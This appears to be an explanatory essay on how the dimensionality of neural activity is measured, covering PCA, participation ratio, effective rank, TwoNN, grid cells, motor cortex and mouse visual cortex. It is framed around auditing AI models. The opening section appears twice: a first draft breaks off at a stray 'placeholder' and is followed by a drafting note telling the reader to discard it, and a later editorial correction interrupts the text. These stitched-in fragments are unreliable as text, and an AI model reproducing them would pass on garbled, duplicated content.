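# The dimensionality of neural activity during learning, and whether manifold methods from neuroscience can audit large AI models

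## What the dimension of neural activity means and how it is measured

The dimensionality of neural activity is the number of independent directions or variables needed to describe what many neurons do together. A recording of 1,000 neurons yields 1,000 firing rates at every moment. But neurons share inputs and drive one another, so their rates tend to rise and fall in joint patterns, and describing the patterns can take far fewer numbers than listing every rate. Perich recalls in *Dimensionality* (2026) that systems neuroscientists began to notice this in the early 2000s, in circuits as different as the locust olfactory system and the primate premotor cortex. A few components often accounted for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

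The same measurement works on artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. These networks consist of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. A unit's output for a given input is its activation, the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) apply one set of geometric tools to both biological and artificial networks, because both process information in hard-to-interpret patterns across many units.

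If the tools work, they might also help audit a model, which means checking whether it has a property its developer or user would want to know about. Their usefulness for this depends first on what "dimension" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Points, axes and variances

Take n neurons or units and give each its own axis. The n activities at one moment are then the coordinates of a single point in an n-dimensional space. Neuroscientists call this the state space; for artificial networks the usual name is activation space. S westheimer placeholder

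The last marker above is a drafting slip of mine, so please discard everything up to this point. The complete section follows.

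## What the dimension of neural activity means and how it is measured

The dimensionality of neural activity is the number of independent directions, or variables, needed to describe what many neurons do together. A recording of 1,000 neurons yields 1,000 firing rates at every moment. But neurons share inputs and drive one another, so their rates tend to rise and fall in joint patterns, and describing those patterns can take far fewer numbers than listing every rate. Perich recalls in *Dimensionality* (2026) that systems neuroscientists began to notice this in the early 2000s, in circuits as different as the locust olfactory system and the primate premotor cortex. A few components often accounted for most of the activity of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

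The same measurement works on artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. These networks consist of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation, and it is the counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) applies the same geometric tools to biological and artificial networks because both process information in hard-to-interpret patterns across many units.

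If the tools work, they might also help audit a model, which means inspecting it to find out whether it has a property its developer or user would want to know about. Whether they can do this depends first on what "dimension" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Points, axes and variances

The activities of n neurons or units at one moment can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. Neuroscientists call this the state space, and researchers who study artificial networks usually call it activation space. The number n is the ambient dimension, which depends only on how many units were measured, not on how they behave.

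Neural activity at many moments, or in response to many inputs, forms a cloud of points whose shape reflects the structure of the activity. The standard first step is to compute the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per unit. The entry for units i and j is the product of the two units' deviations from their means, averaged over all points. The diagonal therefore holds each unit's variance, and the other entries show which units vary together.

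Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original axes with new ones. The first points along the greatest spread of the cloud, the second along the greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, which together form the eigenspectrum. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the variance is 9 along the diagonal where both rates rise together and 1 at right angles to it.

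How many axes does a cloud use, then? One answer is to fix a share of the total variance, commonly 80, 90 or 95%, and count the axes needed to reach it. The trouble is the threshold. For three axes with variances 6, 3 and 1, two axes suffice at 90% and all three are necessary at 95%. Soft counts avoid the cut-off. The most common in neuroscience is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

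The participation ratio equals D when D axes have equal variance and the rest have none, so it is 1 when all the variance is on one axis. For variances of 6, 3 and 1, it is 10² / (36 + 9 + 1) = 100/46, or about 2.17.

Machine-learning researchers more often use the effective rank. Turn the variances into shares of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ), compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

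effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

In the example, the variance shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.898 and the effective rank is about 2.45. The effective rank is never lower than the participation ratio, because the participation ratio squares the variances, which gives large ones more weight and small ones less.

Papers use the name "RankMe" for two different calculations, so they can report different values for the same cloud. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) popularised the measure as a way to judge image models without labelled data. Its version computes the shares from the singular values of the data matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, and gives about 2.82 for the same example. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name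 but uses the variances themselves. Garrido and colleagues also advise against comparing values across different training methods, since rank is only one of the things that affect performance.

Li and colleagues add a third summary, the rate at which the eigenspectrum falls. In many networks the variances roughly follow a power law, with λᵢ proportional to 1/i^α, so the tenth axis has a tenth of the first axis's variance when α = 1 and a hundredth when α = 2. A small exponent means that the cloud spreads over many axes. Unlike the soft counts, the exponent does not depend on the width of the network. With α = 1, a layer of 1,000 units has a participation ratio of about 34, while a layer of 4,000 units has one of about 48. Sample size also matters, because N points can span at most N − 1 directions around their mean and small samples bias the counts.

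### Bent shapes

All these summaries use straight axes, but neural activity can follow curves. Neuroscientists use the word manifold for the curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape on or near which the activity patterns lie. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, interpret it biologically as the collective states a population of neurons can reach, given constraints such as its wiring and the animal's behaviour. Chung and Abbott caution that real data are seldom manifolds in the strict mathematical sense, because noise and sparse sampling leave only a cloud of points around the presumed shape. In work on object recognition, each category has its own manifold, and manifold capacity measures how many manifolds per dimension a flat boundary can separate.

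*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes embedding dimension from intrinsic dimension, a distinction much of the field now uses. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold, however it bends. Perich illustrates the difference with a printed page folded into an origami crane. The page is still a two-dimensional surface, and reading the text requires unfolding it, but locating the wings requires all three dimensions of the folded shape.

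The gap between the two numbers has no upper limit, and a circle is enough to prove it. Let an angle θ run evenly around a circle, and let the activity consist of k harmonics of equal strength:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos kθ, sin kθ)

One number, θ, determines every coordinate, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But the 2k coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so the participation ratio is (2k × ½)² / (2k × ¼) = 2k. The effective rank is also 2k. With ten harmonics, the closed loop's variance is spread evenly across 20 axes.

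Ordinary neurons produce something close to this. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, analysed model neurons that each respond most strongly to one preferred angle, with a bell-shaped fall-off on either side. The variances along the principal axes are the Fourier components of the neurons' covariance, so sharper tuning adds harmonics, and the number of axes needed to capture a fixed share of the variance grows as one over the tuning width. That number also grows exponentially with the number of variables the neurons encode. When neurons are broadly tuned to eight variables, capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 axes. No laboratory records that many neurons from such a population, but the calculation shows that neural activity can need many principal axes even when it encodes only a few variables.

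Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the population holds, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. A higher embedding dimension makes it easier for a simple weighted sum, such as a downstream neuron might compute, to pick out one variable without interference from the rest, but an arbitrarily high one can harm generalisation to new situations. They present this as a hypothesis about computation, and the geometric distinction between the two dimensions holds even if the hypothesis is wrong.

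### The grid-cell torus

The best-known biological case comes from grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal is at one of many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells in one module share the pattern's spacing and orientation and differ only in its offset. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded many hundreds of grid cells in three rats that foraged, ran on a track and slept.

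One module had 149 cells, so its ambient dimension was 149. The researchers ran PCA, kept six components, and reduced those to three with UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data. The result looked like a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because such a picture can mislead, they tested the shape separately. They placed a small ball around each point in the six-dimensional cloud, grew all the balls at once, and recorded which holes appeared and how long each lasted. A torus should show one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these features during foraging in the open arena, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

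A point on a torus needs two coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension is two. The six embedding dimensions can be explained by how grid cells are modelled. *Hexagons all the way down* uses the usual model, in which an idealised grid cell is the sum of three plane waves across the floor.

The offset between two cells shifts each of the three waves, and a shifted wave is a mixture of one cosine and one sine. The activity of every cell in the module is therefore a weighted sum of the same six functions of position. If the offsets cover the pattern evenly, the six variances are equal and the participation ratio is exactly 6. Only two of the three wave phases are free, because the third follows from the other two, so the activity lies on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. A circle written into three harmonics also has a participation ratio of 6, so we can't distinguish a loop from a doughnut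 by the participation ratio alone.

The figure of six dimensions in the recordings was partly a choice. Gardner and colleagues kept six components because the later ones carried little information about position and because the torus was clearest with six. Agreement with theory supports this choice, but six is not an independent count of the dimensions.

The torus also doesn't simply copy the shape of the room, which is two-dimensional but not toroidal. It persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, where movement has only one dimension. The intrinsic dimension of neural activity can thus exceed that of the observed behaviour. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in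 grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key part in the appearance of the torus, so the wiring of the cells may not fully explain it.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

We usually don't know the shape of a dataset in advance, so an estimator of intrinsic dimension has to work without that knowledge. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that relies on the fact that a small enough patch of a curved surface is almost flat. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

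Suppose that the points scatter evenly within the patch and that the patch has d dimensions. The volume of a ball then grows as its radius to the power d. Given a second neighbour at distance r₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius r₂/m is the ratio of the two volumes, which gives

P(μ > m) = 1/m^d

The ratio of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours follows a Pareto distribution whose exponent is the dimension, d. This distribution does not depend on the local density of points. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a plane a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand.

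The logarithm of such a ratio has an average of 1/d. With N points, the estimate is therefore

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 add up to 1.28, so the estimate is 3/1.28, or about 2.3. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the unbiased form, which has N − 1 in the numerator. This correction matters for three points but hardly at all for thousands. Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios and discarded the largest tenth. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) restates the estimator for activations.

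Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. For a heavy-tailed cloud in twenty dimensions, their fit gave 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

Noise is a worse problem. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points from a spiral with one degree of freedom, added random noise to its three coordinates, and got an estimate of 2.99. At the scale of the two nearest neighbours, the noise obscured the curve. More data can make this worse, because neighbours move closer together and the noise becomes larger relative to the distances between them. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it holds steady. For a plane with faint noise in twenty directions, the estimate held steady at 2 with subsets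 of about 1,000 points. Denti and colleagues instead use ratios of distances to more distant neighbours.

Neighbour-based methods tend to underestimate high dimensions, because the number of points needed to populate a patch grows exponentially with the dimension d. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, put the limit of these methods at roughly ten dimensions. Linear counts can be far too high on curved manifolds. A participation ratio of 40 alongside a TwoNN estimate of 8 may therefore mean that the manifold is strongly bent, undersampled, or both. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, makes the general point that such analysis depends critically on the data and on the match between the data and the mathematical tools.

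### Three things called a trajectory

None of these measures uses the order of the points, so shuffling a recording in time changes neither the covariance matrix nor the distances between neighbours. A trajectory is the same set of points in time order, but researchers use the word "trajectory" for three different things.

In neuroscience, a trajectory usually means the path the activity pattern takes while an animal does something. Gardner and colleagues plotted five seconds of a rat's run as a smooth line across the torus, next to the rat's actual path across the floor. The torus is the manifold, and the line is one trajectory on it.

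A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a pattern of activation for each token in every layer. An activity trajectory can follow this pattern from token to token within a layer, or follow a single token from layer to layer. The model's weights stay fixed along either path. Researchers can also collect one point per text, as Li and colleagues do by taking the last layer's activations at the final token. The dimension of the resulting cloud of points describes how activations vary across texts, and may differ from the dimension computed along a single text.

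The third sense is the path the network itself takes during training, as its weights change and, with them, its predictions and internal representations. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. A language model is trained in several stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training, for instance by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to mathematical problems or code that passes its tests.

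Researchers track dimension through training by running the same inputs through every checkpoint and measuring the cloud of activations each time. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) did this for a language model during further training on time series, which are numerical records of quantities that change over time. The effective rank of the model's activations on ordinary text fell from about 165 to about 25, while its predictions of text got worse. Each figure describes the cloud at a single checkpoint. The dimension of the training path is a separate quantity, measured from one point per checkpoint instead of one per input.

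---

In the grid-cell passage, the sentence that names *Hexagons all the way down* twice should read, "*Hexagons all the way down* models an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves across the floor."

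## Reaching monkeys and seeing mice: why brain activity looks low-dimensional in some experiments and not in others

When a monkey reaches for targets, the averaged activity of a hundred neurons in its motor cortex has a participation ratio of about 7. Describing the activity of ten thousand neurons in a mouse's visual cortex as it looks at photographs takes hundreds of axes, and in recordings of up to a million mouse neurons, the number of dimensions was still rising at the largest sizes. These experiments differ in species, task, number of neurons and method of counting dimensions, so it is hard to tell what causes the difference in results. Measurements of language models are also hard to interpret, because a low number can come from the model or from the inputs it received.

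### How many dimensions a task can fill

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, with tasks that involved memory, decisions, sensory detection or movement. In nearly all of them, they found far fewer dimensions than neurons, such as 12 dimensions for 993 neurons in one case and 3 for 300 in another. The dimension counts account for different shares of the variance, so they are hard to compare with one another.

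The gap could be explained by the wiring of the circuit, if it prevents the neurons from producing most patterns, or by the design of the experiment. In the design that Gao and colleagues analyse, researchers repeat each condition many times and average the firing rates, which removes whatever varies from one repetition to the next. The averaged activity then depends only on the variables that define the task. For a monkey reaching in different directions, these are the time since the reach began and the direction of the reach. Because there are two variables, the activity lies on a surface with an intrinsic dimension of two, and its participation ratio depends on how much that surface bends.

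Neurons' firing rates take time to change, which limits how much the path can bend. Let τ be the correlation time, which is roughly how long the population needs to move to an appreciably different pattern. During a reach of duration T, the population can pass through about T/τ different patterns, so the path can't turn into many more new directions than that.

A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose that all the patterns lie equally far from their mean. The participation ratio then equals one divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two patterns, taken over all pairs of moments. If the cosine falls with the time s between the two moments as exp(−s²/τ²), the average squared cosine in a long window is about τ√(π/2)/T, which gives

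PR ≈ √(2/π) × T/τ

The constant √(2/π), about 0.80, is the one that Gao and colleagues use. Direction works in the same way. The full circle measures 2π radians, and Δ is the angle over which the pattern changes appreciably, roughly the width of a typical neuron's tuning curve. The surface reaches the most dimensions when it bends independently along time and direction, so the two limits multiply:

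NTC = √(2/π) × T/τ × √(2/π) × 2π/Δ = 4T/(τΔ)

Gao and colleagues call this number the neural task complexity, or NTC. With more task variables, it is a constant times the product of their ranges, divided by the product of the distances over which activity changes. They proved that the participation ratio of the averaged activity can't exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons.

They applied the theorem to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, that reached from a central point in eight directions.

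| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Average reach, T | 600 ms | 600 ms |
| Correlation time, τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle, Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC, 4T/(τΔ) | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |

For monkey H, the calculation is 4 × 600 / (126 × 1.82) = 10.5. Time contributes a factor of 3.8 and direction a factor of 2.8. The neurons could have supported 109 dimensions, but the task allowed at most about ten.

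### What a low number can mean

Comparing the participation ratio with the number of neurons and the NTC can show what limits the measured dimensionality. If the participation ratio is close to the number of neurons and far below the NTC, the recording is probably too small, and more neurons should raise the ratio. If it is close to the NTC and far below the number of neurons, the task is the limit, and only a richer task will reveal more dimensions. If it is far below both, neither the size of the recording nor the simplicity of the task can explain it, so something in the circuit must be holding the activity to fewer dimensions.

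Gao and colleagues conclude that the task limited the dimension of the activity in both monkeys. When they discarded two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, the dimension of a stretch of activity hardly changed. When they cut the reaches into segments of 100 to 600 ms, the dimension rose in step with T/τ. They predict that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would still give a participation ratio of at most 10.5 for monkey H and 8.6 for monkey G, as long as the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. That may not hold if neurons elsewhere in the area, or of another cell type, change their activity over different times and angles.

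"Close to the NTC" overstates the result for monkey G, whose activity reached only 53% of that limit, against 68% for monkey H. Part of the shortfall may arise because the calculation above assumes patterns of equal strength, while activity that surges at one moment of the reach lowers the participation ratio. Even so, a factor of two is small compared with the gap between 4.6 dimensions and 42 neurons.

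Smooth activity can have a dimension well below the theorem's limit, so it is informative when a recording comes close to it. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical circuit whose activity changes quickly and runs for a long time, which makes its NTC large. Its dimension stays low because its connections amplify a few patterns and damp all the others. A surface that is random apart from being smooth reaches the limit. By this measure, the monkeys' activity looks more like such a surface than like the output of a circuit restricted to a few patterns.

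Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, compared the same monkey data with a model of 800 neurons joined by connections of random strength, with a constant random input representing the behavioural context. If the connections are strong enough, such a network fluctuates chaotically, and over a very long recording its participation ratio is a fixed fraction of the number of neurons. A reach is much too short to show this. It lasts about a second, and correlation times in the cortex are often around 100 ms, so it provides only about ten independent samples of the activity.

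For windows longer than the correlation time, the random network produced dimensions as low as the monkeys'. It fitted badly at shorter windows, where Zhao and colleagues expect the details of single neurons to matter. They also advise caution about the match because it involves strong inputs, for which their approximations are weakest. More importantly, over the durations in the data, the model's predictions span only about three dimensions whatever its settings, and they barely differ from the prediction for neurons that don't interact. This strongly suggests that the dimension measured during a one-second reach can't tell one kind of wiring from another, so the match is poor evidence that motor cortex has random wiring.

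A richer task should raise the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues calculated the NTC for a monkey that reaches to any point on a sphere around its shoulder, which adds a second angle. If activity changes over the same times and angles as before, the NTC is about 25. Perich notes that motor cortex shows more dimensions across a broad set of movements than in the point-to-point reaching common in the mid-2000s.

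When a task consists of P separate stimuli instead of a continuous range, the NTC is P, which matches the sample-size limit described earlier. The same limit applies to artificial networks, so 50 prompts can't reveal more than 50 dimensions, even in a layer with thousands of units.

### Recording as random projection

The measured dimension can be correct even if the shape is wrong. Monkey H's 109 recorded neurons were a tiny fraction of those in its motor cortex, and a different sample might have given a different path. Gao and colleagues explain why the path may still be roughly right.

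If a researcher records two neurons in a circuit of three, the recorded path of activity is the shadow of the real path on a flat surface. If the real path runs at an angle to all three neurons' axes, its shadow looks much the same whichever neuron is missing. Recording a random subset of neurons then works almost as well as a random projection, in which every measurement is a random weighted sum of the activity of all the neurons. Random projections have been studied in detail and preserve distances between points well.

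The reason is a race between an exponential and a count. For a single pair of points, the chance that M random measurements distort the distance between them by more than a fraction ε falls roughly as exp(−cMε²), where c is a constant. To keep P such distances accurate at once, P × exp(−cMε²) has to be small, so M must be somewhat larger than (ln P)/(cε²). Doubling the number of distances therefore adds a fixed number of measurements and does not double them. A more complex task gives the path more distinct stretches, and so more distances to preserve, but the cost grows only with the logarithm. For a smooth surface with K task variables in a circuit of N neurons, Gao and colleagues arrive at

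M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ ln NTC + c₂ ln N + c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants and ε is the worst fractional error in any distance. The total number of neurons also enters through a logarithm, which is why a sample of a hundred from 500 million isn't hopeless. Precision is expensive, though, since halving the error takes four times as many neurons. For the imagined task of reaching to a sphere, they estimate that about 300 neurons would keep the error within 20%.

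All this depends on activity being spread over many neurons. If only one neuron is active along a whole stretch of the path, a sample that misses that neuron flattens the stretch completely, so the result depends on which neurons happen to be sampled. When activity is this sparse, picking neurons is no longer equivalent to mixing them. In simulations of milder sparsity, the number of neurons needed still grew with the logarithm of the NTC, but it started higher and rose more steeply.

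To find out which situation the monkeys were in, Gao and colleagues treated the full recordings as the ground truth and drew smaller samples from them, 200 times for each sample size and duration. They plotted the number of neurons needed for a given error against the logarithm of the duration. The results fitted straight lines well, with R² between 0.83 and 0.98, and random subsets of neurons did nearly as well as random mixtures. Monkey H's activity was therefore spread widely over its 109 recorded neurons, and monkey G's over its 42. It is a separate assumption that those neurons represent the rest of the cortex, and subsampling the same recordings cannot test it.

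*Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* combines recordings from primate visual cortex with simulated networks, and finds that tens of neurons are enough to identify the dominant patterns of shared variability, meaning those that carry most of the variance. A sample that small can still miss many weaker patterns.

### Ten thousand neurons and 2,800 images

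Stringer and colleagues (2019) set out to measure that long list in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. They showed about 2,800 natural images to awake mice and recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. That many images allowed for thousands of dimensions, while the reaching task allowed for about ten.

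The researchers showed every image twice so that they could separate the response to the image from the noise. In ordinary PCA, noise adds variance to every axis and makes activity look higher-dimensional than it is. Their method, cross-validated PCA, projects both responses to each image onto an axis, multiplies the two results and averages over images. The noise in the two responses is independent, so it cancels in the average, leaving the variance caused by the images.

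The variances followed a power law, with the nth variance roughly proportional to 1/n. This pattern persisted after Stringer and colleagues removed the power-law spectrum found in natural images, which suggests that the neurons did not simply inherit the pattern from the images.

An exponent near 1 can be explained as a trade-off between how much information a code carries and how stable it is. A code carries the most information when its spectrum is flat, because each neuron then adds information that the others lack. But if the spectrum falls too slowly, the fine-grained axes hold so much variance that a tiny change in the image greatly changes the response. Stringer and colleagues proved that there is a threshold for how slowly the spectrum can fall before this happens, and the example of a circle illustrates where that threshold comes from.

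Suppose the stimulus is an angle θ and the response consists of the harmonics cos kθ and sin kθ, as in the closed loop described earlier. When θ changes slightly, the kth harmonic changes k times as fast as the first harmonic would at the same amplitude. The squared speed of the whole response is therefore a sum of terms proportional to k² times the variance of each harmonic. Each harmonic has two axes, so the nth axis belongs to roughly harmonic n/2. If the variance along the nth axis is proportional to 1/n^α, the terms are proportional to n^(2−α), and their sum is finite only if α is greater than 3.

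Now let the stimulus vary in d independent ways. The number of harmonics up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the nth axis has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The terms become n^(2/d − α), and the total stays finite only if

α > 1 + 2/d

The threshold is 3 for a single angle, 1.5 for stimuli that vary in four ways, and barely above 1 for natural images, which vary in many more. According to this theory, the mouse's visual cortex spreads its activity over as many axes as it can while still responding similarly to similar images. Eric Shea-Brown, a mathematical neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that the exponent sits in a "cool sweet spot" (*A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced*). The theory also requires steeper spectra for simpler images, and the team found them when it tested such images.

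Other recordings give partial support. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but from only 166 neurons, too few to be sure the value would hold with more. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds a power law in human brain scans that spans nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, although the scans measure blood flow in small blocks of tissue rather than the activity of single neurons.

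The exact value of the exponent is less certain. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) simulated data with a known exponent and found that fitting a power law to the output of cross-validated PCA gives too low a value. Noise tilts the estimated axes away from the directions in which the response to images varies most, so the variances measured along them are wrong. Their alternative estimates the average of the true variances, the average of their squares and so on up through higher powers, then looks for the spectrum that best matches those averages. This method doesn't require estimating axes, and its estimates of the averages are unbiased even when there are fewer images than neurons.

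Applied to the original seven recordings, this method gave a spectrum with a bend. The first ten variances or so fall slowly, with an exponent of about 0.5, and the rest fall with an exponent of about 1.2. Smoothness depends on the tail, so the cortex still meets the condition that the exponent be above 1, but it does not sit right at that threshold. Pospisil and Pillow also question the premise that a flatter spectrum is always more efficient. When the input is noisy, the best code averages over the noise, and its spectrum falls steeply.

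The correction makes mouse vision lower-dimensional by one measure and higher-dimensional by another. To capture 75% of the variance, a pure 1/n spectrum needs 902 axes, while the bent spectrum needs only 357. But the bent spectrum's participation ratio is 1.68 times higher. A 1/n spectrum over 10,000 axes has a participation ratio of about 58, so the corrected figure would be about 98. The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest variances, which are more nearly equal in the bent spectrum, whereas the 75% count depends on how quickly the tail falls off. Pospisil and Pillow point out this conflict in the preprint, but in the abstract of the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), they mention only a "substantially lower-dimensional representation".

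The responses could still lie on a simple curved surface that spans all those axes, as grid cell activity lies on a two-dimensional torus that spans six. Fadanni and colleagues looked for such a surface in the same mouse recordings, using an estimator of intrinsic dimension that works at high values. They got about 150, in line with the participation ratio they computed, and concluded that the responses fill a high-dimensional space rather than follow a low-dimensional curved manifold. When they kept only 32 randomly chosen images, the estimate fell to about 15, even though the mice and neurons were the same. A researcher who had shown only 32 images could therefore have concluded that the activity was low-dimensional.

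### A million neurons and no task

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues gave mice no task and recorded up to a million neurons across the cortex. They used light-beads microscopy, which scans many depths of tissue almost at once. The mice ran on a treadmill, groomed or sat still as they pleased while several cameras filmed them. When recording a million neurons, the microscope takes only about two images a second, so it misses fast changes in activity.

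The number of dimensions carrying a signal that could be told apart from noise kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, all related to behaviour. The others had no obvious link to what the mouse was doing. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to spontaneous movements or sensory input. They involved neurons all over the cortex and changed over periods ranging from less than a second to minutes. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, says "we still don't know" what they do, but suggests that they may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

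"Unbounded" describes this particular count, and a participation ratio for the same activity would be quite different. If 16 axes hold half the variance, the sum of their squared variance shares is smallest when the shares are equal, at 1/32 each. The sum over all axes is therefore at least 16 × (1/32)² = 1/64, so the participation ratio, which is its reciprocal, can't be more than 64, even if there are thousands of further axes. One researcher could correctly report thousands of dimensions and another a few dozen for the same activity.

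Measured by the participation ratio, even growth without limit requires something special. Suppose that all N neurons have equal variance and that r is the average squared correlation between pairs. Then

PR = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If correlations are typically about 0.1 in size, r is 0.01 and the participation ratio levels off at 100, already reaching 91 with a thousand neurons. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates recordings from many brain areas in a similar way and finds that dimension grows more slowly than the number of neurons. This assumes that the additional neurons are as strongly correlated as the recorded ones, which is plausible within a local circuit. Manley and colleagues sampled across the whole cortex, where distant neurons may be less correlated, so r could keep falling as the sample grows. The two results may differ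 because the studies add neurons in different ways.

*Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) shows more clearly how much the growth of the participation ratio depends on the way a sample is enlarged. In a single recording of 11,311 neurons from mouse visual cortex, the ratio rose with sample size with an exponent of 0.25 when stimuli were added at random, 0.30 when whole directions of a moving pattern were added one after another, and 0.35 when neighbouring neurons were added.

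Some growth is inevitable, because a small sample can't display all the dimensions of a large population. If the true participation ratio is d, Amin calculates that n independent samples from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud will show about

d(n − 1) / (d + n)

For d = 100, that is about 33 with 50 samples and 83 with 500. To separate this effect from real structure, Amin compared each way of enlarging the sample with random subsets of the same sizes. For neighbouring neurons, the measured value was 0.346, and random subsets gave 0.342. Only enlarging the sample along stimulus directions gave a value well above the random baseline, at 0.305 compared with 0.065.

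Manley and colleagues also enlarged their samples by adding neighbouring neurons, so how fast dimensionality grows in their data may depend more on sampling than it seems. But Amin's analysis doesn't overturn their main finding, because it uses the participation ratio rather than a count of detectable signals and doesn't test whether the weak dimensions are real.

The absence of a task probably contributed too. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded the sensory cortex of alert rats during stimulation and in the pauses between trials. The dimension grew linearly with the number of neurons in both conditions, but significantly faster in the pauses. A stimulus makes neurons respond together, which lowers the dimension. Averaging over trials lowers it further by removing all activity that isn't locked to the task, and that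 activity makes up most of the dimensions in the million-neuron recordings.

### Constraint or description

Researchers who estimate dimensionality disagree about what a neural manifold is. It may be a constraint, meaning that the circuit could hardly produce other patterns even if a task required them. Or it may be only a compact description of what the neurons happened to do during the experiment.

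Perich, Narain and Gallego take the first view in *A neural manifold view of the brain* (2025). The best support for this view comes from cases in which the structure remains after the task ends. For example, the grid-cell torus persists during sleep, when the animal isn't moving through a room, and a two-variable task can't explain that.

The reaching data provide much less support for the constraint view. A simple task and smooth activity are enough to explain most of the low dimensionality, and a randomly wired network fits the data about as well as anything else. The constraint view could still be true, since a circuit may have strict limits that an undemanding task never tests. But a low participation ratio is not evidence for a constraint without an estimate of how many dimensions the task allowed.

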